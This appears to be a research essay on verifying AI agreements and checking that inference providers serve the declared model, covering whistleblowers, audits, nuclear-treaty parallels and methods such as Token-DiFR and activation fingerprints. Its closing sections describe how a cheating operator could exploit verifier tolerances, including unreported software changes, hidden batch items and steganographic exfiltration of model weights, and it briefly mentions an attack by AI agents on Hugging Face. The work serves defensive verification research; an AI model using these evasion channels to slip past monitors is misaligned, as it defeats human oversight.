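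Besides using recomputation, investigators can test records by looking for contradictions between them. Baker and colleagues suggest checking whether an organisation's cash flows add up and whether its declared activities fit its interests. For example, an AI company that claimed to have spent a billion dollars on weather simulations would attract attention. A company can forge documents, but this is harder when its accountants might report the forgery.

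Such checks could expose a large fraud even though they don't show which model produced a particular reply. They are much weaker against a data centre that does roughly what it declares but uses the wrong model for some customers, because its building, staff and electricity bill would all look normal.

### Relying on people

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification, each of which could in principle cover a whole agreement. Three rely on people rather than monitoring devices.

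| Layer | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The clearest view of what the chips do | Chips may be insecure or come from untrusted suppliers |
| Network taps | Can be added to existing chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Physical sensors, combined with recomputation | Can be added to existing chips | Imprecise, with unsolved technical problems |
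| Whistleblower programmes | Simple and ready to use | Depend on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Simple, with precedents | Accomplices may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | May need no cooperation from the other side | Third parties cannot easily check the findings |

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that states could set up whistleblower programmes and interviews in less than a year. Whistleblowers might receive guarantees of asylum and a way to report that withstands intense state surveillance. Baker and colleagues add that employees could confidentially see some of their employer's declarations and regularly meet the verifier in person. An engineer who knows a cluster was training a new model could then notice that the declaration describes something else.

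A violation is more likely to be exposed when more people know about it. Baker and colleagues count 287 listed contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini. If 287 people knew about a secret project and each had an independent 1% chance of exposing it in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so that year would be 94%. With ten people, it would be about 10%. The true figures could be much lower, because real colleagues are not independent: a government can choose loyal staff and watch them all.

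These methods are therefore better suited to large training projects than to inference. Baker and colleagues doubt that the methods would reliably detect small-scale deployment, which needs few people. Large projects may also need fewer people as AI systems take over more of the engineering. Human sources can still help protect the technical layers, because a state that wanted to sabotage monitoring equipment would need engineers to find a weakness and technicians to exploit it, and any of them might reveal the plan.

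Intelligence agencies can also watch for the effects of AI. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, they might infer the capability of a country's widely deployed models from its economy and state of automation. But AI research and cyber operations could use powerful models without such visible effects, and these uses would particularly worry a rival.

### Opening the companies or closing the data centres

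In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies called for an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. Choussat and Khoja (2026) argue in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* that a slowdown need not wait for such technology. They are answering sceptics who believe a deal with China would need futuristic tools to make it cheat-proof, and they propose that both countries give auditors comprehensive access to their major AI companies.

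Physical access is enough for some tasks. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) describes inspectors who would visit data centres to count chips, look for tampering and audit security, perhaps under an arrangement like the START nuclear treaty. Auditors with wider access could read internal plans, question engineers and watch experiments, so a company would find it hard to hide a major research programme from them. It is less clear whether they could detect a company secretly using one model in place of another to answer requests, because they would need to test the logs as well as read them.

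Qualified auditors may also be hard to find, because industry would want to hire the same people. AMC Insights (2026), published at Uppsala University, reports that international nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers in frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The rules auditors enforce would also become outdated quickly, because AI capabilities change in cycles of 6 to 24 months, whereas the chemical weapons protocols of 1997 still largely hold.

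A simpler but more disruptive approach would be to close data centres until the tools for checking them exist. Inspectors could count the chips and confirm that they were switched off, and satellites could look for heat from sites that were supposed to be idle. Nobody would need to recompute anything, because any substantial workload would be a violation. But closure would also stop every legitimate service that those data centres provide. Scher and colleagues' agreement is meant to preserve access to current, safe applications, as most governments would presumably want. The verifier then has to distinguish permitted workloads from prohibited ones. Closure would postpone this problem and could give researchers time to work on it.

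### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963, the Soviet Union and the United States were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States asked for seven, according to the essay in War on the Rocks. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspections would provide assurance of compliance, but they would also create opportunities for espionage.

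No expert had derived either number from the science. Suppose 50 suspicious tremors occurred in a year and one was a secret test. Three random inspections would have a 6% chance of finding it, and seven would have a 14% chance. Inspectors would have improved those odds by picking the most suspicious tremors, but no government could calculate how much remaining doubt it should accept. Similarly, for AI, a statistician can work out that 3,000 clean checks cannot rule out a false share of 0.1%, but governments have to decide whether that is acceptable.

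The negotiators never agreed on a comprehensive ban. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the category that required intrusive verification. This supports a limited version of Cankaya's claim. The two governments did not ban tests they could not check to their satisfaction, but they still banned others. An AI agreement could similarly limit large training runs and leave most inference unrestricted.

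The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that the access needed to verify compliance can reveal weaknesses that an adversary might exploit, so more checking does not necessarily make agreement easier. The problem is worst where permitted and prohibited activities share a facility. A missile silo has one purpose, but a fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons. AI clusters are large and visible like silos, but like fermenters they have several uses. The same chips may serve customers, intelligence analysts and the armed forces. A monitor checking how a cluster is used could learn how quickly a state can mobilise its computing power and where its bottlenecks are.

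As AI systems get better at helping monitors detect prohibited training runs, they could also get better at extracting secrets from apparently harmless reports. Even a series of short compliance statements might reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments, and a rival could store the statements and analyse them again with future systems. If the parties limit what monitors may see, more doubt about compliance remains, and domestic opponents of the agreement can use that doubt to demand more access.

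The essay proposes designing monitoring so that the inspected party can confirm what the monitor collected, kept and disclosed. It acknowledges that nobody knows whether this is possible for AI clusters when the adversary is a state. If it is, the concern about secrecy would strengthen the case for verifiable computation, because a sealed machine that recomputes a sample and releases only a verdict would reveal far less than auditors with free access to the company. If such machines leak information, a government might prefer to rely on a few interviews and accept more uncertainty.

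### What auditors have to do in 2026

Current rules on AI audits mostly concern companies and the models they release. California's legislature has passed SB 813, which would require the state to certify independent organisations by 1 January 2028. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that these organisations could test frontier models before release. Such a test can show that a model has dangerous capabilities, but not, by itself, that customers later receive the same model.

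Article 92 of the European Union's AI Act of 2024 allows the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, appoint independent experts to do so, and request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. Stan reports that Europe appointed 60 independent experts in June 2026. With this access, they would learn a great deal about the model they examine, but Baker and colleagues warn that a dishonest operator might recognise an evaluator's requests and handle them differently.

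Six technology companies signed a White House accord on 29 September 2026. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). An auditor of internal controls would normally check whether a company has suitable procedures and follows them.

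None of these duties proves what a company's chips computed. Domestic regulators may need such proof less than rival states do, because regulators can go to court and a company cannot imprison employees who speak to them. But auditors can depend heavily on the companies they examine. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. According to Stan, the investigation used about $400,000 in free API credits from OpenAI and a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack.

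### Which rules need verifiable computation

The argument that monitoring agreements need verifiable computation is strongest when a rule covers which model is in use or how it behaves, and the prover is a state that can control its own staff.

| Rule | Evidence that could support it | Is verifiable computation necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| Keep certain data centres closed | Inspections, power readings and satellite images | No |
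| Follow agreed security practices | Interviews, documents and whistleblowers | No |
| Do no large-scale training on known chips | Chip counts, slow external connections and interviews | Not always |
| Deploy only approved models | Commitments to the weights and recomputed samples | Yes, against a rival state |
| Run a safety filter on every request | Recomputed samples of the filter's decisions | Yes, against a rival state |
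| Give other countries access to a particular model | Recomputed samples of the replies they receive | Yes, if they distrust the provider |
| Prevent forbidden uses of an approved model | Verified records and a judgement of their content | Yes, but it is not enough |

Security practices are easy to check through staff because most employees would know whether they had to follow them. A ban on large-scale training is harder to check. Counting chips and slowing the connections between them may be enough as long as large training runs need thousands of closely connected chips. But if developers learn to train powerful models across many small sites, or if the ban has to cover a model's abilities as well as its size, the verifier will need to know more about each workload.

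Baker and colleagues list access to a particular model as a possible rule under benefit-sharing. A country might give up its own AI project in return for using another country's best model. It would then want to know that it was getting that model and not a weaker one, and interviewing the provider's engineers would be a poor substitute for checking the model's replies.

States can make some agreements before they can check all of these rules. Harack and colleagues conclude that existing hardware is enough to verify some agreements, while others need major investment in new infrastructure. They think states could verify rules on AI development and deployment in data centres within a few years with a serious effort. Until then, states could agree to limits that inspectors and informants can reasonably check, and add rules about individual models as the tools for checking them become reliable.

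## Checking outputs by re-running them within a tolerance

A verifier that has a prover's records can repeat a computation and compare the results, but two honest runs rarely match in every digit. AI chips round numbers, and the rounding depends on conditions that the prompt and seed don't determine. Many recomputation methods therefore allow a tolerance, a difference between the claimed and recomputed results that the verifier accepts as harmless.

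### How rounding changes a reply

AI chips store numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and a separate exponent for the scale. Because results are rounded to fit, the order of additions can change a sum. For example, suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. The exact sum is 1,008.

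Real chips often keep only two or three significant digits too, and they add much longer lists. The order of addition depends partly on the batch size, so the same request can produce slightly different logits from one minute to the next. This usually doesn't change the reply. But if two tokens are almost tied, a tiny change can reverse their ranking, and the model then continues from different text.

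*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article by the AI company Thinking Machines, describes a test in which the company sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, 1,000 times. The temperature was set to zero (greedy decoding), which removes random sampling, but the replies still came in 80 different versions. All of them agreed for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 replies began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The most common version appeared only 78 times, so a verifier that required identical text would have rejected the great majority of these honest runs.

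Individual tokens are much more stable than whole replies. *MarginGate* (Chu, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) measured how often a change of batch size alters a greedy token, counting only the positions before a reply first diverges. The rate was between 0.3% and 1.3% across five open models and three sets of mathematics and programming problems. For Llama-3.1-8B on one of the mathematics sets, it was 0.48%. If each token independently had a 0.48% chance of changing, fewer than one in a hundred 1,000-token replies would stay the same.

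Most of these changes happen at near-ties. In the Llama and Qwen models that Chu and colleagues tested, the alternative token was always among the top three candidates. But in a smaller model derived from DeepSeek's R1, the alternative was outside the top 50 in about 10% of changes.

*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that the number and version of the chips, as well as batch size, affect greedy replies. Reasoning models are especially sensitive, because a small early difference can lead to a different chain of thought and sometimes a different answer.

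An outsider who sees two different replies to the same request cannot tell whether rounding caused the difference or the operator changed the model. The metadata that services return with their replies doesn't settle this. In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026), 22 of 100 identical requests to a hosted model returned a different ranking when repeated, although the model name and the other visible metadata stayed the same. Some services also return a code that identifies the server's configuration. DeepSeek's code was constant, but only 88% of repeated requests produced full agreement. OpenAI's code took 19 values in one day, and pairs of replies with the same code agreed no more often than pairs with different codes.

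### Scoring a token under a shared seed

Karvonen and colleagues designed Token-DiFR (token divergence from reference), a check that allows for rounding. The verifier runs the prover's finished reply through the model in one prefill pass, so it predicts each token from the text the prover produced. If a near-tie changes one token, the verifier sees a mismatch at that position, but the later positions still line up.

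The prover and the verifier also use the same seed. The random draws *g* are then identical on both sides, so any disagreement about the token comes from the logits ℓ. The verifier calculates the totals at temperature T from its own logits and finds its preferred token, *v*. It then compares *v* with the token *c* that the prover claims:

score = (ℓᵥ + T · gᵥ) − (ℓ꜀ + T · g꜀)

The score is zero if the tokens are the same. Otherwise, it is the margin by which the verifier's token beat the prover's.

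In this invented example, the online store's chatbot has to say what time of day a parcel will arrive. The temperature is 1. Each cell in the last three columns gives the logit, then the sum of the logit and the draw.

| Token | Shared draw | Verifier | Honest prover on other hardware | Prover with a 4-bit copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| morning | 0.40 | 3.00 → 3.40 | 3.02 → 3.42 | 2.60 → 3.00 |
| afternoon | 0.90 | 2.52 → 3.42 | 2.51 → 3.41 | 2.15 → 3.05 |
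| evening | 0.70 | 1.90 → 2.60 | 1.91 → 2.61 | 2.45 → 3.15 |

The verifier would have chosen "afternoon". The honest prover reports "morning" because rounding reversed the order of two nearly tied words, and its score is 3.42 − 3.40 = 0.02. The prover with the 4-bit copy reports "evening" and scores 3.42 − 2.60 = 0.82. The verifier computes both scores from its own totals, so it doesn't need either prover's logits.

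Unlike a simple count of mismatches, the score separates these two cases, because rounding mostly swaps tokens that were nearly tied, while a different model sometimes picks one that was well behind. If the prover claims a token that the verifier's top-k or top-p filter would have removed, that token's score is infinite, so Karvonen and colleagues cap the scores to stop a few rare tokens from dominating the result.

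### From scores to a verdict

A 4-bit copy picks the same token as the original at more than 90% of positions, and those positions all score zero. The verifier therefore averages the scores over many tokens and compares the average with a threshold. To set the threshold, it first runs the agreed model on hardware it trusts and records the averages. For a false-alarm rate of 1%, it picks a value that only 1% of these averages exceed.

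Karvonen and colleagues tested the method on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. They ran each model in nine configurations:

- a reference configuration on one H200 chip, using the inference program vLLM;
- four honest variants, which used older A100 chips, split the model across four chips, did both, or replaced vLLM with software from Hugging Face;
- four deviations, which used 4-bit weights, an 8-bit cache, a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, or the wrong seed.

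The cache holds intermediate results for earlier tokens so that the model does not have to recompute them, and an operator can save memory by storing each value in 8 bits instead of 16. Each configuration generated up to 512 tokens for each of 2,000 prompts. The paper reports about a million tokens per configuration, but its tables show between 0.4 and 0.8 million. Half of the tokens were used to set up the detectors and half to test them.

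The table shows the average score and how often the prover's token matched the verifier's. The averages leave out tokens that the verifier's filter would have removed.

| Configuration | Llama 3.1 8B: matches | Llama 3.1 8B: average score | Qwen3-30B-A3B: matches | Qwen3-30B-A3B: average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 99% | 0.00 | 99.9% | 0.00 |
| Honest, one A100 chip | 99% | 0.00 | 97% | 0.02 |
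| Honest, Hugging Face software | 99% | 0.00 | 95% | 0.06 |
| Temperature 1.1 | 97% | 0.00 | 99% | 0.00 |
| 8-bit cache | 97% | 0.01 | 96% | 0.02 |
| 4-bit weights | 92% | 0.04 | 93% | 0.05 |
| Wrong seed | 76% | 0.51 | 85% | 0.27 |

Karvonen and colleagues say that over 98% of tokens match between an honest prover and the verifier, which is true of most of their honest runs but not of every run with Qwen3-30B-A3B. A high match rate is also less impressive than it sounds, because at least three quarters of the tokens match even with the wrong seed. One token is often so likely that the random draws make no difference.

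The researchers measure detection by the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a random sample from a deviating run scores higher than one from an honest run. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For 4-bit weights, the AUC passes 0.999 within 300 tokens, or a couple of hundred words. But this figure covers all thresholds, including ones with many false alarms. The next table covers Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models to check, and includes only thresholds with a false-alarm rate below 1%.

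| Tokens in the sample | Wrong seed | 4-bit weights | 8-bit cache | Temperature 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| 300 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| 3,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Under this stricter standard, the verifier needs about 1,000 tokens to detect 4-bit weights and 10,000 to detect an 8-bit cache. An arms-control verifier that makes thousands of checks a day would need a far lower false-alarm rate, and therefore even larger samples.

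A sample of 10,000 tokens usually comes from many replies, so the check covers the sample as a whole rather than each reply. If only a tenth of the tokens come from a 4-bit copy, the average rises by only a tenth as much as it would if they all did. The verifier then needs roughly a hundred times as many tokens to detect the change, because the random variation in an average shrinks with the square root of the sample size. It could judge each reply separately, but 500 tokens are enough to detect 4-bit weights most of the time and too few to detect an 8-bit cache.

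### Honest provers with different hardware

Whether the honest runs used to set the threshold all ran on the same hardware hardly matters for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, but it matters a great deal for Qwen3-30B-A3B. For that model, the honest run with Hugging Face's software has a higher average score (0.06) than the 4-bit copy (0.05). The 4-bit copy still stands out because the verifier's filter would have removed 1.1% of its tokens, compared with 0.2% for the honest run. Karvonen and colleagues do not know whether the variation comes from the model's design, which sends each token through only some of its parts, or from the inference software.

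They decided that the Hugging Face run differed too much to count as harmless noise and left it out of their main honest baseline. They say that users have to make this judgement for themselves. With the remaining honest runs pooled, the average score still detects a wrong seed, 4-bit weights and an 8-bit cache, but misses the change in temperature even with 10,000 tokens. This is unsurprising, because at a temperature of 1.1 the tokens match the verifier's more often than they do in an honest run on an A100 chip. Including the Hugging Face run in the baseline makes the 8-bit cache hard to detect as well.

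Averaging the scores also misses a simulated bug in which the software ignores the logits on one token in every hundred and picks one of the top two candidates at random. Combining only the most extreme scores detects this bug with 10,000 tokens. Karvonen and colleagues therefore recommend running several detectors side by side, but each extra detector can raise its own false alarms, so the verifier would have to set every threshold a little higher.

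The problem largely disappears if the verifier uses the same software and type of chip as the prover and splits the model across chips in the same way. The average score then detects even the smallest deviations in all three models within a few thousand tokens. The verifier therefore has good reason to require the prover to log its hardware and software, and to keep matching equipment itself.

Karvonen and colleagues also suggest an easier way to set the threshold. The verifier takes one reference configuration, deliberately alters it, for instance by using an 8-bit cache, and accepts any output that deviates no further than the altered configuration's does. This avoids testing every kind of honest hardware, but it also means that a prover could use an 8-bit cache without failing the check. A dishonest prover may use the same tolerance for more than saving memory.

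### A spot check of five public services

Anyone with a copy of an open model can use Token-DiFR on a commercial service by sending requests at temperature zero. That setting involves no random draws, so nobody has to share a seed. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues sent 2,000 prompts to each of five services that offered Llama 3.1 8B and collected about half a million tokens from each. They compared the services' scores with those of their own copies, run at several levels of precision.

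Groq scored between the full 16-bit model and the version with an 8-bit cache, which fits its claim to serve the model at close to full precision. SiliconFlow scored near the 8-bit model, as advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra scored higher. The researchers found from the replies that Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older chat template with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of the difference. A high score is therefore evidence that a service runs a different specification from the verifier's, but not necessarily a worse one.

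Re-running temperature-zero requests can catch honest mistakes, but it doesn't protect against a covert adversary, which could serve those requests correctly and use a cheaper model for everything else. Ordinary traffic at higher temperatures can be checked this way only if the verifier knows the seeds.

### Fingerprints of a model's activations

A model's activations carry much more information about its computation than its tokens do, because two runs can produce the same token from different logits. If the prover saves a short summary of the activations during the run, called an activation fingerprint, the verifier can use it to detect differences even where every token matches.

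Activation-DiFR, the companion method from Karvonen and colleagues, makes these fingerprints by random projection. At a given token, a model's activations form a list *a* of D numbers, where D is 4,096 or more in modern language models. Both sides use a shared seed to generate the same random matrix P, which turns the long list into *k* numbers, for example eight. Each of the eight is a different weighted sum of all the activations. The prover saves f = Pa. The verifier later recomputes the activations as *â*, calculates P*â* in the same way, and measures the distance between the two results:

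d = ‖Pa − Pâ‖

The method relies on the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a 1984 theorem that random projections roughly preserve the distances between points. The projection shrinks all distances by about the same factor, so activations that were far apart usually remain further apart than activations that differed only through rounding. The verifier can therefore compare eight numbers instead of thousands.

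With these fingerprints, the AUC for detecting 4-bit weights in Qwen3-30B-A3B passes 0.999 after two tokens. If the false-alarm rate has to stay below 1%, four tokens are enough, compared with about 1,000 for Token-DiFR. Detecting an 8-bit cache takes 16 to 20 tokens. The verifier can thus judge a single reply with confidence, which removes most of the dilution problem. But the prover has to modify its inference software and save extra data as it runs. It saves little data if it takes fingerprints only at some positions. Detecting an 8-bit cache in Llama 3.1 8B with an AUC of 0.999 requires about 0.3 bytes per token, or 150 bytes for a 500-token reply.

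An earlier method, *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante et al., 2025), makes its fingerprints from the largest activations because rounding disturbs small values more than large ones, particularly when two numbers nearly cancel. The prover records only the 128 largest values in the model's last layer, along with their positions. To save space, it stores them as the coefficients of a polynomial that passes through all 128 points. This takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, compared with 262 kilobytes for the full activations. The verifier recomputes the activations, finds the largest values again and checks whether they agree closely enough with the stored ones.

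Ong and colleagues report that TOPLOC detected every change of model, prompt or precision in thousands of replies from three models, with no false alarms. Karvonen and colleagues dispute part of this, saying that TOPLOC's single threshold for all models does not work for small deviations such as quantization. Ong and colleagues themselves discuss 8-bit inference among the method's limitations. The problem may lie more in the threshold than in the fingerprint. When Karvonen and colleagues trained a separate detector for each model, TOPLOC's fingerprints also detected 4-bit weights within a few tokens, though Activation-DiFR achieved the same accuracy with 25% to 75% less data.

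Both methods require the verifier to run the whole model. Sun and colleagues avoid this in SVIP, where the prover compresses the activations with a small trained network and the customer checks the result with another. The check takes less than a hundredth of a second. On average it rejects 3.5% of honest replies and accepts fewer than 3% of replies from smaller models, so a customer needs several queries to be sure. It also depends on a secret that the platform gives to the customer. If the scheme had no secret, a prover could forge passing values 99.9% of the time. SVIP is designed to recognise much smaller models, which is easier than recognising a quantized copy of the right one.

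### A matching fingerprint does not show who wrote the text

A model's activations depend on the text it processes, regardless of where that text came from. If someone runs a Shakespeare sonnet through Llama, a verifier that recomputes the activations will find a match, although Llama did not write the sonnet. Karvonen and colleagues say that such fingerprints prove "reconstructability" rather than "generation authenticity". A match shows that the text and the activations are consistent, but it is not evidence of how the tokens were chosen.

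This may not matter much for a provider that wants to save money, because it would still have to run the correct model over the cheaper model's text to produce valid fingerprints. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that the provider would incur the same costs it was trying to avoid. They probably overstate the cost, since the provider could process the finished text in a single prefill pass, which is much faster than generating it. Still, that pass would cancel a good part of the saving.

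A state or a thief may have motives other than saving money, such as passing off text from an undeclared model as the work of an approved one or hiding a message in the text, and would willingly run the extra pass to do so. Token-DiFR guards against this better because it tests the choice of each token. With the seed fixed, an honest run can produce only one token at most positions and two or three at a near-tie. Text from another source would soon contain tokens that the model would not have chosen with that seed. Karvonen and colleagues recommend using both methods, so that the fingerprints test the forward pass and the token scores test the sampling.

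Even with a fixed seed, rounding differences in honest inference can change which token is produced. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) calculates which tokens are possible and treats the choice between them as the channel an adversary could still use.

### Tests that need only samples of text

Many customers cannot obtain seeds or fingerprints, but they can still send a service many prompts and check whether the replies resemble those of the advertised model. Karvonen and colleagues describe two such tests.

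Model equality testing, by Gao, Liang and Guestrin, compares a set of replies from the service with a set from a trusted copy of the model. It measures the similarity of two replies by the number of positions at which they differ, and compares similarity within each set to similarity between the sets. If both sets come from the same model, replies from different sets should resemble each other as much as replies from the same set. The customer doesn't need access to logits or to the service's software.

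The rank-based uniformity test, by Zhu and colleagues, collects one reply to each prompt from the service and typically 100 from a local copy of the model. It scores each reply by how highly the local copy ranks its tokens, then finds where the service's reply falls among the local ones. If the service runs the same model, its replies should fall at each position about equally often over many prompts. If they cluster at one end, the service is probably running something else.

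Both tests compare distributions, so they need many samples, and they are weak against small changes. Zhu and colleagues report that their test could not reliably distinguish 8-bit models from the originals, while Token-DiFR needs a few thousand tokens. *Broken on Arrival* (2026) cites another study that found output-based checks unreliable when a provider quantizes the model or replaces it for only some requests.

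Quantised versions may be easier to recognise when the model is larger. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) tested a simple classifier that uses only short sequences of characters on the replies published by Gao and colleagues. It recognised the 4-bit version of Llama 3 70B perfectly and the 8-bit version almost perfectly, but on the 8-billion-weight model it did about as well as chance. It also could not tell which of nine companies had produced a reply, scoring 13% where guessing would give 11%.

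Researchers are now choosing prompts that reveal more. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* uses requests for random output, and *One Token Is Enough* (2026) builds a profile of each model from the distribution of its one-token answers. Customers can run these audits without the provider's cooperation or knowledge.

A provider that expects a statistical audit has more room to cheat than one that has to match a seed, because many different texts fit the same statistics. Karvonen and colleagues showed this with cross-entropy, which measures how improbable the tokens are on average. When they adjusted the temperature of a 4-bit copy so that its average cross-entropy matched the original's, detectors based on cross-entropy did little better than chance, while Token-DiFR remained accurate. If the concern is honest mistakes and no seed is available, cross-entropy is a reasonable substitute, but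 it needs five to ten times as many samples to detect deviations such as quantization.

### Access to weights and seeds

Token-DiFR and Activation-DiFR both require a copy of the weights, so a company can use them on its own servers and anyone can use them on open models, but customers of a closed model cannot. Karvonen and colleagues' abstract for ICML 2026 therefore describes Token-DiFR as a method for open-weight models. Rival states would face the same obstacle unless the recomputation ran on a machine that keeps the weights secret.

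*IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes another way to check closed models. The auditor sends requests that look like any other customer's. After receiving the replies, the auditor picks some at random and asks the company to prove how far the deployed model's logits were from those of the claimed full-precision model. Rounding would make it infeasible to prove that the exact computation was carried out. Over many requests, these distances form a distribution, and a substituted or degraded model should shift it by more than rounding does. The auditor still has to set a tolerance for how large a shift is acceptable.

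A company could also avoid rounding differences by defining one exact version of its model and proving computations on that version. But this version may behave differently from the one customers use. In one experiment in *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), such a "canonical" model and its ordinary 32-bit counterpart had different most likely tokens at around 15% of positions. That is about twice the mismatch rate of the 4-bit copies in the Token-DiFR experiments.

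Seeds are easier to share than weights. vLLM already lets a client set a seed for each request, and its sampling code is public and only a few dozen lines long. A provider with its own sampling code would have to disclose it or offer a standard mode for customers who want to check. Karvonen and colleagues would like providers of open models to agree on a common procedure, because otherwise the verifier has to write a separate check for each.

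Many providers also use speculative decoding, which can make inference two to three times faster. A small draft model proposes several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. The large model accepts the tokens up to the first one it rejects, which it replaces. If it accepts them all, it adds one more. Random draws are used differently in each of these cases, so the Token-DiFR score can't be applied unchanged. Karvonen and colleagues outline a solution in which the prover records how each token was produced and the verifier runs both models, but they did not test it. Other versions of speculative decoding follow different rules and would need their own checks. Constrained decoding, which forces a reply into a fixed format such as a valid tool call, might also need its own check.

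## How much freedom a tolerance leaves to a cheating operator

A tolerance keeps an honest prover from failing because of rounding, but it also gives a dishonest prover some choice over its output. In the earlier parcel example, a tolerant verifier has to accept either "morning" or "afternoon" because their totals differ by only 0.02. An honest prover reports whichever word its chip produces, but a dishonest one could choose the word deliberately to send an accomplice a "yes" or a "no".

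For a given claim, the prover's degrees of freedom are the set of results that the verifier would accept. If the set contains N results, choosing among them can convey at most log₂ N bits. A 500-token reply with ten places where either of two words is acceptable has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 acceptable versions, so it can carry 10 bits, or 0.02 bits per token. The set is vastly larger if the verifier doesn't know the seed. Karvonen and colleagues write that providers have "almost no degrees of freedom" when the seed is shared.

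Cankaya names three ways a covert adversary could use the freedom that a tolerance leaves. It could hide messages in its outputs, change its inference software without reporting it, or add unreported items to a batch. The last two don't require the adversary to choose its outputs. They go unnoticed if the declared computation and the real one both give results that the verifier accepts.

### Unreported changes to the software

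An operator might declare one version of its inference software and run a faster one. If the declared version would need ten hours for a day's requests and the faster one needs eight, the operator can use the chips for two hours of unlogged work.

Cankaya tested which false declarations a verifier could detect by recomputing the results on a different type of chip. Cankaya divided the difference in results under a false declaration by the difference that the change of chip causes on its own. If this ratio is well above 1, the false declaration stands out, but if it is near 1, the verifier can't distinguish it from the effect of changing chips. One test covered kernels, the small programs that carry out single operations on an AI chip, such as a matrix multiplication.

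| What differs from the declaration | Ratio in prefill | Ratio in decode |
|---|---|---|
| Format of the 4-bit weights | 26.7 | 21.0 |
| Software for the attention part | 10.5 | 5.0 |
| Batch size | 1.08 | 1.03 |
| Kernel for the same 4-bit weights | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Number of chips that share the model | 0.90 | not reported |

The tests, which used small Qwen models and two generations of Nvidia chips, suggest that a tolerant check limits changes that greatly affect the numbers but misses a swap of one kernel for another. The verifier can limit the prover further by recomputing on the same type of chip, which removes most of the noise. It can also estimate how fast the declared work would run on the best available software and ask what the chips did with the rest of their time.

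A tolerance on a model's internal values leaves a similar gap. In the scheme *TAO* (2025) describes, the verifier accepts intermediate results within a set distance of its own. Honest devices typically differ by a millionth to a hundred-thousandth, so a prover that wanted to change the model's final answer would have to coordinate many tiny deviations. Tolerances based on mathematical worst-case bounds leave the prover more freedom because they are usually looser than those based on measured errors.

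### Unreported items in a batch

A server that processes 64 declared requests in one pass might process eight undeclared ones alongside them. In Cankaya's experiments, the number of other requests in a batch affected the result for the first request, but their content never did. The declared outputs can therefore reveal at most that the batch was larger than reported. This signal is lost when the outputs are checked on a different type of chip. It was also lost on the same type of chip when Cankaya checked generated text in a single prefill pass, which is how Token-DiFR saves time.

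The extra requests still need memory and chip time. In this example, they make up a ninth of the server's work, so a verifier that knows what the hardware can do might notice that output is lower than expected. The prover also has to get the results out of the building, which is difficult if network taps record all traffic. Another safeguard is to require the prover to record the batch size of every pass and to use kernels whose rounding depends on batch size. Some newer kernels, such as those in DeepSeek-V4, give the same result at every batch size, and Cankaya warns that this makes the batch size undetectable from outputs alone.

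### A game between a thief and a warden

Steganography is the practice of hiding messages in ordinary-looking content. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, November 2025, last revised March 2026) calculates how much information a prover could hide this way in outputs that a verifier accepts. The adversary has taken over a company's inference server and wants to smuggle the model's weights out in replies to customers. The company logs every prompt, reply and seed, and a separate server recomputes a random sample of the replies.

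They describe the contest as a game:

1. The adversary prepares an encoder, which sits in the server, and a decoder outside.
2. The game draws a random string of *n* bits, which stands for the weights, and a random seed.
3. The encoder sees both and writes a reply of up to ℓ tokens.
4. The verifier, in the role of a warden, examines the reply and the seed. If it flags the reply, the adversary loses.
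5. Otherwise, the decoder reads the reply and tries to reconstruct the string. The adversary wins if every bit is right.

In the main version, the decoder also knows the seed. The warden's rule is secure if it rarely flags honest replies and the adversary wins barely more often than by guessing.

The warden scores each token by the probability that an honest run with the same seed would have produced it, given normal rounding differences. This builds on the seeded scoring of Token-DiFR. A token that every honest run produces has a surprise of 0 bits, one with a probability of 1/2 has 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 has 10 bits. The warden accepts a reply if its surprise averages at most *r* bits per token.

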